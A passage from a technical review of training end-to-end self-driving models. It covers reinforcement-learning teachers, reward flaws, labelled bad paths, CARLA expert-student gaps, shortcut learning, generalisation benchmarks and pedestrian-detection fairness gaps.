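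*LaWanle* (2026) reports the clearest negative result. It tested several further-trained versions of a driving model on 57 turns in AlpaSim. None did measurably better or worse than the control overall, but each left the road on 6 to 11 turns, compared with 1 for the control. Training on recovery data made the model better at correcting artificial pushes like those in the data, but this did not carry over to turns it drove undisturbed. The training also lowered the AlpaSim score by 0.020 (uncertainty interval from almost zero to 0.041).

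### Leaving out the driver's path

All of these methods still begin with a model that imitates people. *DriveZero* avoids human paths altogether. The engineers first train a teacher that receives the positions of road users, a map and the state of traffic lights, but no images. It starts with random behaviour and learns by trial and error in simulated versions of 922,703 nuPlan scenes, with up to 196,608 running at once. At each step it receives the reward

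r = h + (1 − d) · (g + q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆ / 110)

Here h is a penalty for a collision or for leaving the road, d is 1 if such an event ends the drive and 0 otherwise, and g is a bonus of 0.5 for first reaching a goal. The six q terms each run from 0 to 1 and cover crossing lanes, keeping to the centre of the lane, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. Because the formula multiplies them, a good score on comfort can't make up for a zero on time to collision. A drive has 110 steps, so perfect driving earns 1 point from this part of the reward.

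The teacher then relabels the dataset by producing a path for every recorded scene, and the camera-based planner learns to reproduce these paths from the images.

On nuPlan the teacher averages 93.57 over six tests when it also searches ahead, trying up to 64 alternative actions in a short simulation before each move. Without the search it averages 93.01. The recorded drivers average 83.1, but three of the six tests use reactive traffic, which puts replayed drivers at a disadvantage. The fairer comparison uses the three tests with replayed traffic:

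| nuPlan test set | Recorded driver | Teacher | Teacher with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| Test14-hard | 86.0 | 90.0 | 91.1 |
| Test14-random | 94.0 | 94.5 | 95.9 |

The teacher still scores higher, by about 3 points on average with the search and 2 without it. On NAVSIM's standard test, the camera-based planner matches the recorded drivers' overall score of 94.8, but it scores higher on progress (93.1 against 87.5) and lower on avoiding collisions (99.0 against 100, which NAVSIM's filter guarantees for the drivers). That one-point gap is equivalent to about 120 collisions in 12,000 scenes. The report illustrates the gain in progress with scenes in which a driver hesitates although the road looks clear, but some of these drivers may have been reacting to an unlabelled hazard.

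A smaller version of the planner scored 93.92 when trained on human paths and 93.61 when trained on the teacher's paths, so replacing the human paths did not help by itself. The score rose to 94.41 when the engineers also used the teacher to generate paths to other destinations, such as a right turn where the driver had gone straight. Compared with human paths, this raised the collision score from 98.76 to 99.17, equivalent to about 50 fewer collisions. The benefit came from having several correct paths for each scene, since a recording contains only the path the driver took.

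Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, removed the driver's path without training a teacher. Their planner chooses from a fixed list of 16,384 paths. For every training scene, software calculates the extended NAVSIM score of each path on the list, and training moves the planner's probabilities in the direction

Σₐ Ψ(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

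where π(a | s) is the probability that the planner chooses path a in scene s, and Ψ is the path's score after some adjustments. Most reinforcement learning tries a few actions and learns from their results. This method compares all of them at once.

Suppose the list has only three paths at a junction, all equally likely at first. A full stop scores 0.90, a rolled stop scores 0.95 because it makes more progress, and driving into crossing traffic scores 0, so the average is about 0.62. Training sharply lowers the probability of the collision and raises the probability of both stops, but it raises the rolled stop's probability slightly more.

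On the first stage and the rendered second stage of NAVSIM's harder test combined, the planner scored 45.5, compared with 41.7 for a similar planner that also learns from human paths. On the standard test, imitation was slightly better. The comparison there includes a version that relabelled each scene with its single best-scoring path:

| What the planner learned from | Avoiding collisions | Consistency of successive plans | Overall |
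|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's path | 98.5 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| The best-scoring path | 96.6 | 18.5 | 76.7 |
| The scores of all paths | 97.5 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| The same, with a penalty for abrupt changes of plan | 97.8 | 77.2 | 85.3 |

Relabelling with the highest-scoring path did much worse than copying the driver. Many paths in a scene score almost equally well, so the highest-scoring one can jump from one side of the lane to the other from one moment to the next. A driver's path is at least consistent with what they did a moment earlier. The relabelling arithmetic in the theory section assumed that the developer had a consistent, better path to substitute for the driver's.

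### Faults in the reward and the simulator

A model that never copies a driver can still learn to make rolling stops if its reward ignores stop signs. Both the extended NAVSIM score and the teacher's reward in *DriveZero* ignore them.

The teacher in *DriveZero*, for example, receives the state of the traffic lights, but its reward does not penalise running a red one. In a separate, smaller experiment, the engineers counted violations in scenes where the recorded driver had obeyed the light. The teacher ran the light in 3.88 per cent of them. Adding a penalty for red lights reduced this to 2.03 per cent, but it also lowered all six nuPlan scores by between 1.2 and 3.1 points, because nuPlan's score does not take traffic lights into account. A developer who chose between the two versions by their nuPlan scores would therefore pick the one that runs more red lights. The headline results come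 from the version without the penalty.

The omission is less visible in the camera-based planner. On the first stage of NAVSIM's harder test, it scores 99.8 for obeying traffic lights, about the same as planners that imitate people. This score may miss some violations, though. Zhang and colleagues report in a later paper on the same benchmark that the test waives a penalty when the recorded driver committed the same fault, so a model may lose no points for copying the driver's mistake.

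A reward also sets how much one kind of failure matters relative to another. *DriveZero* deducts 1 point for a collision and 2 for leaving the road, before an adjustment for speed. If a car can avoid a crash only by driving onto the verge, crashing could therefore earn the higher reward. When Li and colleagues rewarded only the safety parts of the score, their planner scored 98.6 on avoiding collisions but 63.3 on progress, and 72.0 overall. Adding rewards for progress and comfort raised the overall score to 85.3 but lowered the collision-avoidance score to 97.8, equivalent to almost 100 more collisions in 12,000 scenes.

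Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, trained the same planner on human paths, on a rule-based NAVSIM score and on both:

| Training signal | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the road | Time to collision | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paths only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Rules only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 88.7 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 93.6 | 84.0 | 88.8 |

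The planner trained with rules stayed on the road much better than the one trained by imitation, but it lost almost twice as many points for collisions, even though its training score counted collisions. Shang and colleagues attribute this to aggressive driving. Human paths evidently contain information about caution that the rules miss, such as how much room to leave for a cyclist who might wobble. Training without human paths removes this information along with the drivers' bad habits.

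Human driving also remains in the data in less obvious ways. Li and colleagues built their list of paths by grouping recorded driving from nuPlan, and the teacher in *DriveZero* aims for points that the recorded driver later reached. The list of 8,192 paths in *AXE* also comes from recordings, and its planner can't make a tight U-turn because the list doesn't include one.

Simulators add their own faults. In *DriveZero*, a vehicle that appears partway through a recording enters the simulation only if the teacher's car is within 5 metres and about 20 degrees of where the driver was, because it might otherwise appear on top of the car. The teacher's road may therefore become emptier as it departs further from the recording. *Lao Siji* corrects the model's speed only upwards, partly because the original model slows to a stop in closed loop and partly because the benchmark penalises slow driving.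 *OPTED* found that changing the controller that turns a planned path into steering and braking could improve the driving significantly without changing the model.

Rendered images can even change which design scores better. Li and colleagues tested their largest network with the planner choosing from either a whole list or half of it. On 244 real scenes, the whole list scored 76.1 and the half list 73.4. On 4,164 rendered scenes, the whole list scored 50.5 and the half list 59.9. A developer who tuned the planner on the rendered scenes would have picked the version that did worse on real ones. The images may not be the only cause, because the rendered scenes also start from unusual positions.

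### Labelling bad paths

Deleting a rolled stop from the training data leaves the model with only the absence of that path to learn from, and a network can still produce paths it was never shown. Keeping the path and labelling it as bad lets the training process steer the model away from it.

*DriveDPO* does this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a technique from language models that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. The planner is first trained on human paths and the rule-based score together. It then draws 1,024 paths for each scene from a list of 8,192. The preferred path is the one that does best on a combination of the score and closeness to the driver. The rejected path is unsafe, with a score below 0.3, but as close as possible to what the driver did. The loss for a pair is

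L = −log σ( β [ log(π(a₊)/π₀(a₊)) − log(π(a₋)/π₀(a₋)) ] )

where a₊ is the preferred path, a₋ is the rejected one, π is the planner's probability for a path, π₀ is the same probability before this stage, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With β at 0.1, the loss starts at 0.693. If the planner doubles the probability of the preferred path and halves that of the rejected one, it falls to 0.626.

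The choice of a near miss matters because imitation barely penalises it. A path 40 centimetres from the driver's has a small squared error even if those 40 centimetres put a wheel over the kerb. Shang and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the rejected path:

| Rejected path | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the road | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no DPO) | 97.9 | 97.3 | 88.8 |
| The worst on the combined measure | 98.4 | 97.5 | 89.3 |
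| The unsafe path closest to the preferred one | 98.1 | 98.2 | 89.7 |
| The unsafe path closest to the driver's | 98.5 | 98.1 | 90.0 |

Of the 1.2 points gained, 0.5 came from using pairs and 0.7 from choosing bad paths that resemble the driver's. The paper's results therefore show a gain of 0.7 over ordinary pairs, although its text gives the full 1.2. The 0.7 is the better evidence for labelled near misses, since both versions had the same extra training. Most of the 0.7 came from staying on the road, and the collision score rose by only 0.1.

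Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, isolated the bad examples more carefully. Their model predicts future video together with a path. For each scene they searched a list of about 16,000 paths for those that lie on average between 0.3 and 1 metre from the driver's and receive an extended NAVSIM score of zero. They found at least one for 85.8 per cent of the training examples and used up to 16 at a time. The loss then includes the term

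max(0, 0.9a − d)

where a is the average distance between the bad path and the driver's, and d is the distance between the bad path and the model's. If the bad path is 0.8 metres from the driver's, the penalty applies whenever the model comes within 0.72 metres of it. A model that matches the driver exactly pays nothing, so the penalty doesn't conflict with imitation.

This term treats a bad path as a place to avoid. The researchers also gave the network the current image with either the driver's path or a bad one, and trained it to rank the driver's path higher. The network does this ranking only in training, so it adds almost no computation in the car.

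On NAVSIM's harder test, the original model scored 37.7. Further training raised this to 38.2 without bad examples, 39.1 with the distance penalty, 38.8 with the ranking task, and 40.4 with both. The bad examples therefore added 2.2 points beyond extra training alone. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the benchmark has no separate validation set and the researchers reported their tuning on the test itself. The other settings they tried scored between 39.0 and 39.8, still above 38.2.

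As in *DriveDPO*, the improvement is in staying on the road. The score for this rose from 88.7 to 94.4 in the first stage and from 75.8 to 78.0 in the second. The score for avoiding collisions fell slightly in both, from 96.8 to 96.6 and from 79.5 to 79.2. This is likely because a path less than a metre from a safe one clips a kerb more often than it hits a car, so most of the bad examples may have involved kerbs.

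The closed-loop results are less encouraging for rare, dangerous situations. In HUGSIM, the overall score rose from 27.2 to 30.6, but all of the gain came from the easy scenarios, where scores went from 64.0 to 81.7. Scores fell from 16.1 to 14.2 in the hard scenarios and from 12.6 to 10.8 in the extreme ones, which include aggressive drivers. Zhang and colleagues note that the benefit varies with difficulty.

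Both methods use a score to pick bad paths from a list. They don't use recordings of people driving badly. *TakeAD*, which Zhang and colleagues describe as related work, comes closer to this because it builds its pairs from moments when a human expert took over from the system.

Rolling stops would need a different label, because Shang and colleagues' procedure would probably choose them as the preferred path. At an empty junction where the driver rolled through, the rolled path is the closest to the driver's, makes more progress than a full stop and breaks no rule in the score. A developer could instead use the stop-sign formula from the audits to reject the rolled path and pair it with a full stop at the same line. Each rolling stop that the formula caught would then supply a training pair, whereas a filter would have discarded the recording, but any that it missed would still count as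 good driving.

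## Experiments in which the training data were clean from the start

Deleting every bad clip would leave a dataset of only good driving. Recordings of human drivers are probably never that clean, but demonstrations from the CARLA simulator come close because a program does the driving. Experiments in CARLA therefore give the most direct evidence of what a perfect filter could achieve.

Many researchers use the program PDM-Lite as the expert. It reads the exact position and speed of every road user from the simulator, plans a path along the route and picks a speed that keeps it clear of the vehicle ahead. It then predicts where all road users will be over the next two seconds, and sets its target speed to zero if its car would overlap with another. Some of its drives still go wrong, but researchers can leave those out. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) describes a training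 set that contains only successful drives.

A model trained on the expert's driving, often called the student, usually receives only camera images and lidar measurements. If bad demonstrations were the main cause of unsafe driving, the student should be nearly as safe as the expert.

### Expert and student on the same routes

CARLA's driving score penalises some infractions more heavily than others. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the penalty factors as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one stop sign scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 48.

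On long routes a car can raise this score by stopping before it makes more mistakes. Zimmerlin and colleagues had their model stop after 1.5 kilometres on CARLA's hidden test routes, so it completed less than 12 per cent of them in the filtering experiment. They proposed a normalised score that depends on infractions per kilometre instead.

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) compared two experts with their students. The table also includes PlanT 2.0, a student that receives the exact positions of nearby objects instead of images. Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of roughly 1.5 to 2 kilometres and lacks the newer kinds of difficult encounter. The Town 13 routes average 12.4 kilometres, with around 100 encounters each, and none of the students whose results appear in that column had trained in Town 13.

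| Driver | Bench2Drive score | Bench2Drive routes without an infraction | Longest6 v2 score | Town 13 normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite (expert) | 97.0 | 92.3% | 73 | 58.5 |
| TransFuser++, trained on PDM-Lite | 83.5 | 67.3% | 23 | 2.1 |
| PlanT 2.0, trained on PDM-Lite | 92.4 | 83.8% | 75 | 13.4 |
| LEAD (expert) | 96.8 | 96.6% | 73 | not given |
| TransFuser v6, trained on LEAD | 95.2 | 86.8% | 62 | 4.0 |

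TransFuser v6 comes within two points of its expert on the Bench2Drive score, but it commits an infraction on about 29 of the 220 routes, compared with 7 or 8 for the expert. The gap between the model and the expert widens on longer routes and is very large in an unfamiliar town.

PlanT 2.0 helps to separate poor perception from poor driving decisions because it is given the positions of the objects around it. It matches its expert on Longest6 v2, so imitating clean driving can work when the model has this information and the situations are simple. On the Town 13 routes it falls far behind the expert, and even a version trained in that town scored only 28.6, so better perception alone would not close the gap.

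### Which faults remain

Zimmerlin and colleagues divided the Bench2Drive results into five groups of routes. The table shows the percentage completed without any infraction.

| Kind of route | PDM-Lite | TransFuser++ |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 88.8 | 58.8 |
| Overtaking | 93.3 | 57.8 |
| Emergency braking | 98.3 | 83.3 |
| Giving way | 90.0 | 40.0 |
| Traffic signs | 93.7 | 82.1 |

The student falls furthest short of the expert at giving way. Every model's score on the giving-way routes is a multiple of 10, so there may be only ten of them. Some of the failures occur because TransFuser++ has no rear camera and can't recognise an emergency vehicle coming up behind it. The gap is smallest for traffic signs, although a car can also fail one of those routes by hitting something.

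Collisions are by far the most common infraction. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) counted 1.63 collisions with vehicles per kilometre for TransFuser++ in Town 13, or about 20 on a route of average length. Red-light and stop-sign violations were much rarer. Gerstenecker and colleagues report a pedestrian collision rate of 0.00 for the expert on Longest6 v2 and 0.03 for PlanT 2.0.

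This is only weak evidence that clean demonstrations prevent bad habits more effectively than they prevent crashes, because a car meets far more vehicles than stop signs. It could run a fair share of the signs it reaches and still commit few violations per kilometre.

A model can also learn to violate stop-sign rules without an example to copy. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a model that learned by driving among copies of itself, with no demonstrations, and commonly committed stop-sign violations. The researchers watched recordings of 117 violations and found that the model stopped at stop signs only when another vehicle was approaching the junction. In 24 per cent of the recorded cases, it did stop to give way, but before or after the place where the CARLA simulator requires it.

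The same researchers inspected 110 red-light violations and estimated that about 84 per cent happened when the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car is not yet fully inside the junction, but the training penalty did not, so some recorded infractions come from this difference in definitions.

### An expert with too much information

PDM-Lite reacts to things its student can't see, such as pedestrians behind parked vehicles. The student then has to learn to brake either for no visible reason or for parked vehicles.

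Zimmerlin and colleagues, who found that an expert that braked later produced safer students, describe how a student can fail to brake for a pedestrian at night. The pedestrian is barely visible until the headlights reach them, and by then the expert would already have slowed down. The student is still driving too fast at that point, and none of its training examples cover that situation.

Nguyen and colleagues changed the expert so that its decisions depend on what a student could observe. Their version, LEAD, ignores road users outside the camera's view and considers only the traffic lights within it. LEAD also allows for uncertainty. PDM-Lite has access to other vehicles' exact speeds, so it can pass safely through gaps that a student would misjudge. LEAD brakes near visible hazards even if no collision is predicted, drives more slowly in darkness and heavy rain, and treats oncoming vehicles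 as larger than they are when it turns across their path.

The researchers then trained TransFuser++ on the same amount of driving from each expert, before changing the model as well.

| Version | Longest6 v2 score | Bench2Drive score |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ trained on PDM-Lite | 22.5 ± 4.4 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |
| The same model trained on LEAD | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |
| Target point enters the network earlier | 40.7 ± 2.9 | 87.3 ± 0.5 |
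| Three target points instead of one | 42.1 ± 0.8 | 89.3 ± 0.5 |
| More data and sensors, larger network | 62 ± 1 | 95.2 ± 0.3 |

Changing only the expert raised the Longest6 v2 score by 11.5 points, about half its original value. This closed 23 per cent of the gap to the expert. On short routes, the score rose by just over 1 point.

Nguyen and colleagues stress that the new expert, LEAD, drives no better than the old one. Both score 73 on Longest6 v2, but LEAD completes 93 per cent of the distance and the old expert completes 100, which implies that LEAD commits slightly fewer or milder infractions. LEAD also completes more Bench2Drive routes without an infraction. Its cleaner driving may therefore explain a little of the student's gain, but the difference between the experts looks too small to explain most of it.

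As with the early braking, a filter for bad driving would keep PDM-Lite's close passes, because they succeed. They become dangerous only when a model with less information than PDM-Lite copies them.

### Shortcuts in faultless driving

The remaining rows of the table mostly concern the target points along the route, which KE:SAI also treated as a shortcut. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, found that nearly all the leading CARLA models relied on these points to recover from steering errors. A model that has drifted out of its lane can get back by heading for the next point, without recognising the lane. The expert always drives towards the target point, so the cue is reliable throughout the training data.

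Nguyen and colleagues report that when the target point lies in the next lane, the model steers sharply towards it and ignores traffic and obstacles in between. The model also fails to plan a coherent path when the point is behind the car, as can happen in a roundabout. Both failures occurred in clear weather and light traffic.

The problem persisted when the researchers improved the model's understanding of the scene, which earlier work had blamed. TransFuser++ mixed in the target point near the end of its calculation, through a small component that let the point dominate. Removing this component and supplying the point earlier raised the Longest6 v2 score from 34.1 to 40.7. Adding the previous and next points, so that the model could tell a lane change from a bend, raised it to 42.1, though this further gain is within the uncertainty. The revised model left its route more often because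 it had lost the shortcut of snapping back towards the points.

Gerstenecker and colleagues found other shortcuts by moving objects in PlanT 2.0's input and watching how its plan changed. The clearest involves overtaking. When roadworks block the lane and traffic is coming the other way, the expert waits until the road is clear before pulling out, so in the training data a car that has already turned towards the other lane always has a clear road. The researchers rotated the stationary car in four such scenes, with traffic still coming. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the model's planned speed jumped to that of normal driving.

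This cue would have been less reliable if the data had included a driver who pulled out, saw an oncoming lorry and pulled back in, but a filter for bad driving might well delete that clip. The cleanness of the data is therefore part of the cause, as in the argument about recovery examples.

Other failures had similar origins:

- PlanT 2.0 swerved for roadworks in the opposite lane, but ignored roadworks in its own lane once the researchers removed the cones and left the warning sign. CARLA's roadworks all look much alike, so the model could learn to react to cones without learning what blocks a road.
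- The expert changes lanes along nearly the same curve each time. When the researchers placed the car closer to the obstacle, the model did not steer more sharply, and its path ran into the obstacle.
- PDM-Lite passes very close to obstacles. Its student makes small errors, returns to its lane slightly too early and scrapes them.
- After a crash, the model often kept accelerating, because none of its examples showed a crash or what to do next.

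The researchers had shifted and rotated the car in some training examples, which reduced the overtaking problem but did not remove it. They recommend more varied obstacles, less predictable experts and larger safety margins. Only the larger safety margins would change how safely the expert drives.

### Turns

Clean recordings can also contain too little of a manoeuvre. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small model on 448 half-minute drives by the simulator's autopilot. The recording program selected a balanced mix of left turns, right turns and straight routes. But a car spends most of a half-minute drive approaching and leaving the junction, so turns made up only 10.5 per cent of the quarter-second windows used for training.

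By the end of training, the average squared error was about 2.6 times as high in left turns and 2.3 times as high in right turns as on straight road. A filter that dropped windows with mixed steering directions may have increased the error in turns, because it removed some of the moments when a turn begins.

These errors are open-loop, measured on unseen parts of the same recordings, so they don't show that the model failed at turning. Kieto reports that the model drove for hours without a collision, with no other traffic on the road, but describes this as an observation, not a controlled measurement.

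*LaWanle* measured turns directly, in three simulators that rebuild real recordings. The models learned mostly from human driving, so their data were not clean by design, but people nearly always make ordinary right-angle turns correctly. The benchmark contains 57 turns from AlpaSim, 113 from Odyssey and 99 from HUGSIM, where the car attempts each turn from eight slightly different starting positions. The table shows the percentage of turns that six released models and a replay of the human driver passed.

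| Driver | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| AutoVLA | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| DrivoR | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| WA-JEPA | 9 | 33 | 68 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66 | 28 | 42 |
| garage | 54 | 41 | 51 |
| Human driver (replayed) | 100 | 89 | 88 |

The models passed 36 per cent of turns on average. Four of them succeeded on 86 to 95 per cent of turns in NAVSIM, even under a stricter rule, because each plan there starts from a place the human driver reached. The car hit another vehicle in only one in ten failed turns. In the rest, it usually left the road, hit something beside it or did not take the turn.

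Small errors in direction seem to cause many of these failures. Rotating the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction made the three models tested this way fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. Moving it sideways by 5 centimetres caused 1 failure in 176 attempts. Rotating each plan slightly to correct for the car's heading error fixed 36 of 71 failed turns, while rotating the plans by the same angle in a random direction fixed 3.

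When the model called garage planned from the human driver's positions inside a junction, its plans strayed too far from the human path in only 2 to 3 per cent of frames. The figure was 12 per cent when the model drove itself. Bad demonstrations are unlikely to explain this difference, which is compounding error. Further training on the model's own driving helped. It was one of two stages that raised a lane-keeping model's pass rate on AlpaSim from 19 to 76 per cent. Leaving out the examples labelled from the model's own positions reduced that gain by 9 percentage points.

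### Unfamiliar scenes

CARLA models are often tested in the same kinds of situations they were trained on. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of short routes to test what happens when one thing changes. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road and traffic. One contains a standard CARLA situation or plain road. The other might replace a crossing pedestrian with an animal, turn a parked car to an odd angle or block the road completely.

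Three of the seven models tested, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0, had learned from PDM-Lite. The success rate is the percentage of routes completed without an infraction.

| Driver | Familiar route | Changed route | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | 8.7 | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 | 6.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | 14.0 | 19.8% |
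| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | 24.3 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 27.0 | 31.8% |
| Average of the seven | 63.0 | 48.0 | 15.0 | 22.8% |
| PDM-Lite, extended | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.7 | 1.8% |

The paper's headline figure, an average fall of 22.8 per cent, is relative and corresponds to 15 percentage points. *BLUE* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, gives the formula as the difference in scores divided by the score on the familiar route. The extended PDM-Lite shows that nearly all the routes are solvable, but the researchers had rewritten it to handle the new situations, so its small fall doesn't mean that rule-based planners generalise better than learned ones.

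The size of the fall depended on what the model had to do. Gerstenecker and colleagues assessed the four strongest models with a measure that combined driving score and success rate. On average, this measure fell by 7 per cent when the car had to slow down for something that looked different, by 34 per cent when it had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 54 per cent when the situation called for new behaviour.

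In the standard training scenarios, the car can always get past an obstacle. In tests where trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road, the correct response was to stop and wait for 60 seconds. Models often drove on, including PlanT 2.0, which received the obstacles' exact positions. In one case, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle in its way and still planned to drive at full speed. When people were walking along the lane, SimLingo collided in 87 per cent of cases.

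Changes to stop signs had less effect. Snow, stickers and other coverings made no difference to three of the four models. The fourth, SimLingo, had stop infractions in 33 per cent of scenarios, up from 6 per cent, although it still recognised the signs and mostly stopped too far from the line. These percentages are consistent with 6 runs in 18 and 1 in 18, so the 6 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often a model trained on clean driving runs an ordinary stop sign.

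### What CARLA leaves open

CARLA's traffic follows scripts, and its roads and objects come from a small set. *LaWanle* excluded CARLA because models can overfit to it. Some of the failures above may therefore be less common in models trained on real roads, where roadworks vary from site to site. The number of towns in the training data also affects results. TransFuser v6 scored 14.7 on the Town 13 routes when its training data included that town and 4.0 when it did not.

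The expert, PDM-Lite, is also imperfect. Its average penalty factor on the Town 13 routes is 0.41, close to the 0.36 that two collisions with vehicles would produce. It also sometimes crosses a junction ahead of an emergency vehicle when it should give way. Gerstenecker and colleagues changed that behaviour and manually removed some collisions that CARLA doesn't penalise. CARLA doesn't penalise speeding either, so a high score doesn't guarantee lawful driving.

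Part of the gap between expert and student may not arise with human recordings, because people can't see through parked vans. They do, however, notice things that a car's cameras miss. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to human demonstrations. They attribute much of the gap that remains after their changes to compounding errors, which also affect models trained on human recordings.

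These experiments also don't compare clean data with bad data, so they show which failures remain when the demonstrations are clean, but not how many more there would be if the expert drove like an ordinary person. This would be easy to test in CARLA. A researcher could program PDM-Lite to roll through 30 per cent of stop signs, then train one model on all of its drives, a second on the drives left after filtering, and a third on an equal number from the unaltered expert. Counting each model's rolled stops on the same routes would show how much of the behaviour the filtering had removed.

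## Fairness tests: unequal detection and treatment of road users

The CARLA experiments count faults per route or per kilometre without distinguishing between pedestrians, so they cannot reveal risk transfer, in which failures are concentrated on groups such as children or wheelchair users.

A driving system may detect some people less reliably than others, or it may detect everyone but stop less readily for some. Filtering bad driving out of the training data does little about the first problem, because the recorded driver may have seen a child whom the system fails to detect.

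### How a detection test works

Most of these tests use a pedestrian detector, a network that draws a box around each person it finds in an image and gives the box a confidence score. Modular driving systems contain such a detector, but an end-to-end model may not output boxes, so the results apply to it only indirectly.

Researchers start with street images in which people have already drawn a box around each pedestrian. Annotators add a label such as "child" or "adult". The detector then processes the images, and a pedestrian counts as found if a predicted box overlaps the hand-drawn one closely enough. The overlap is the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the usual minimum is 0.5. The miss rate for a group g is

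MR(g) = missed(g) / (found(g) + missed(g))

and the gap is the difference between two groups' miss rates, in percentage points.

The result of a fairness test depends on how confident the detector must be for a bounding box to count. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* that the general-purpose detector YOLOv12-S missed 6 per cent of pedestrians when every box counted and 62 per cent when only boxes scoring at least 0.75 counted. A gap between groups of road users measured at one threshold may be much larger at another.

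Groups can also differ in how large they appear, how often they are obstructed and how well lit they are. Researchers can check whether these differences affect the results by repeating the comparison using only pedestrians who appear large, are unobstructed or are seen in daytime.

### Skin tone

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) ran an early test of this kind in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, using BDD100K, a collection of driving images from New York and the San Francisco area. They took pedestrians who appeared large and clearly visible in the images and sorted them into lighter and darker skin tones using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin by how it reacts to sunlight. The test set had 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. The table shows the average precision of eight detectors trained on ordinary photographs. This score, out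 of 100, rises as a detector finds more people and falls as it draws more false boxes.

| Overlap required | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 67.1 | 55.9 | 11.2 |

The detectors found lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around those with darker skin. A badly fitting box could cause errors in a system that uses it to judge distance, but missing the person would be worse.

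Leaving out partly hidden people widened the larger gap to 12.5 points, so obstruction does not explain it. But Wilson and colleagues estimated that they could measure a single detector's score only to within about 17 points for darker-skinned people and 8 for lighter-skinned people. Confirming a 5-point gap would require about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. The gap appeared in every detector, but all were tested on the same 487 people. It also appeared in the larger training set, which is somewhat better evidence.

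*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported different results from a larger test, which ran eight detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets with an overlap threshold of 0.5. The abstract of the 2025 journal version gives the same sample sizes and the same gap for children. The table shows average miss rates across the eight detectors.

| Group | People labelled | Missed by day | Missed at night |
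|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 2,724 | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 789 | 27.2% | 44.0% |
| Male | 8,805 | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Female | 7,265 | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Adult | 19,524 | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Child | 591 | 41.3% | 63.2% |

The average difference by skin tone is not statistically significant by day or at night. Three of the eight detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often over all the images, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. This fits the 2019 result at the same overlap. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite the 2019 study as finding lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light, but at night its detector did better on them, and the sample had only 15 of them. Neither study shows that detectors generally miss darker-skinned people more often, although both cover only people visible enough for annotators to judge their skin tone.

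### Children, and women at night

The gap between children and adults is much larger. On average the detectors missed 43.9 per cent of children and 23.8 per cent of adults, a gap of 20.1 points. Every detector missed a significantly higher share of children than of adults, and the gap was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

A more accurate detector does not necessarily have a smaller gap in miss rates between adults and children. Faster R-CNN missed 5.2 per cent of adults and 26.1 per cent of children, a rate five times as high. CSP missed 37.7 per cent of adults and 50.4 per cent of children. Replacing CSP with Faster R-CNN would reduce misses for both groups but widen the gap from 13 to 21 percentage points.

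Li and colleagues suggest that size is part of the cause, since children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes. Comparing children and adults whose boxes are equally tall would test this. But such a comparison could match a 1.1-metre-tall child 20 metres away with a 1.76-metre-tall adult 32 metres away. Even if the detector missed the two equally often, the car would have 12 metres less in which to stop for the child. The unmatched gap is therefore a better measure of the danger on the road, although the size-matched gap helps a developer find the cause.

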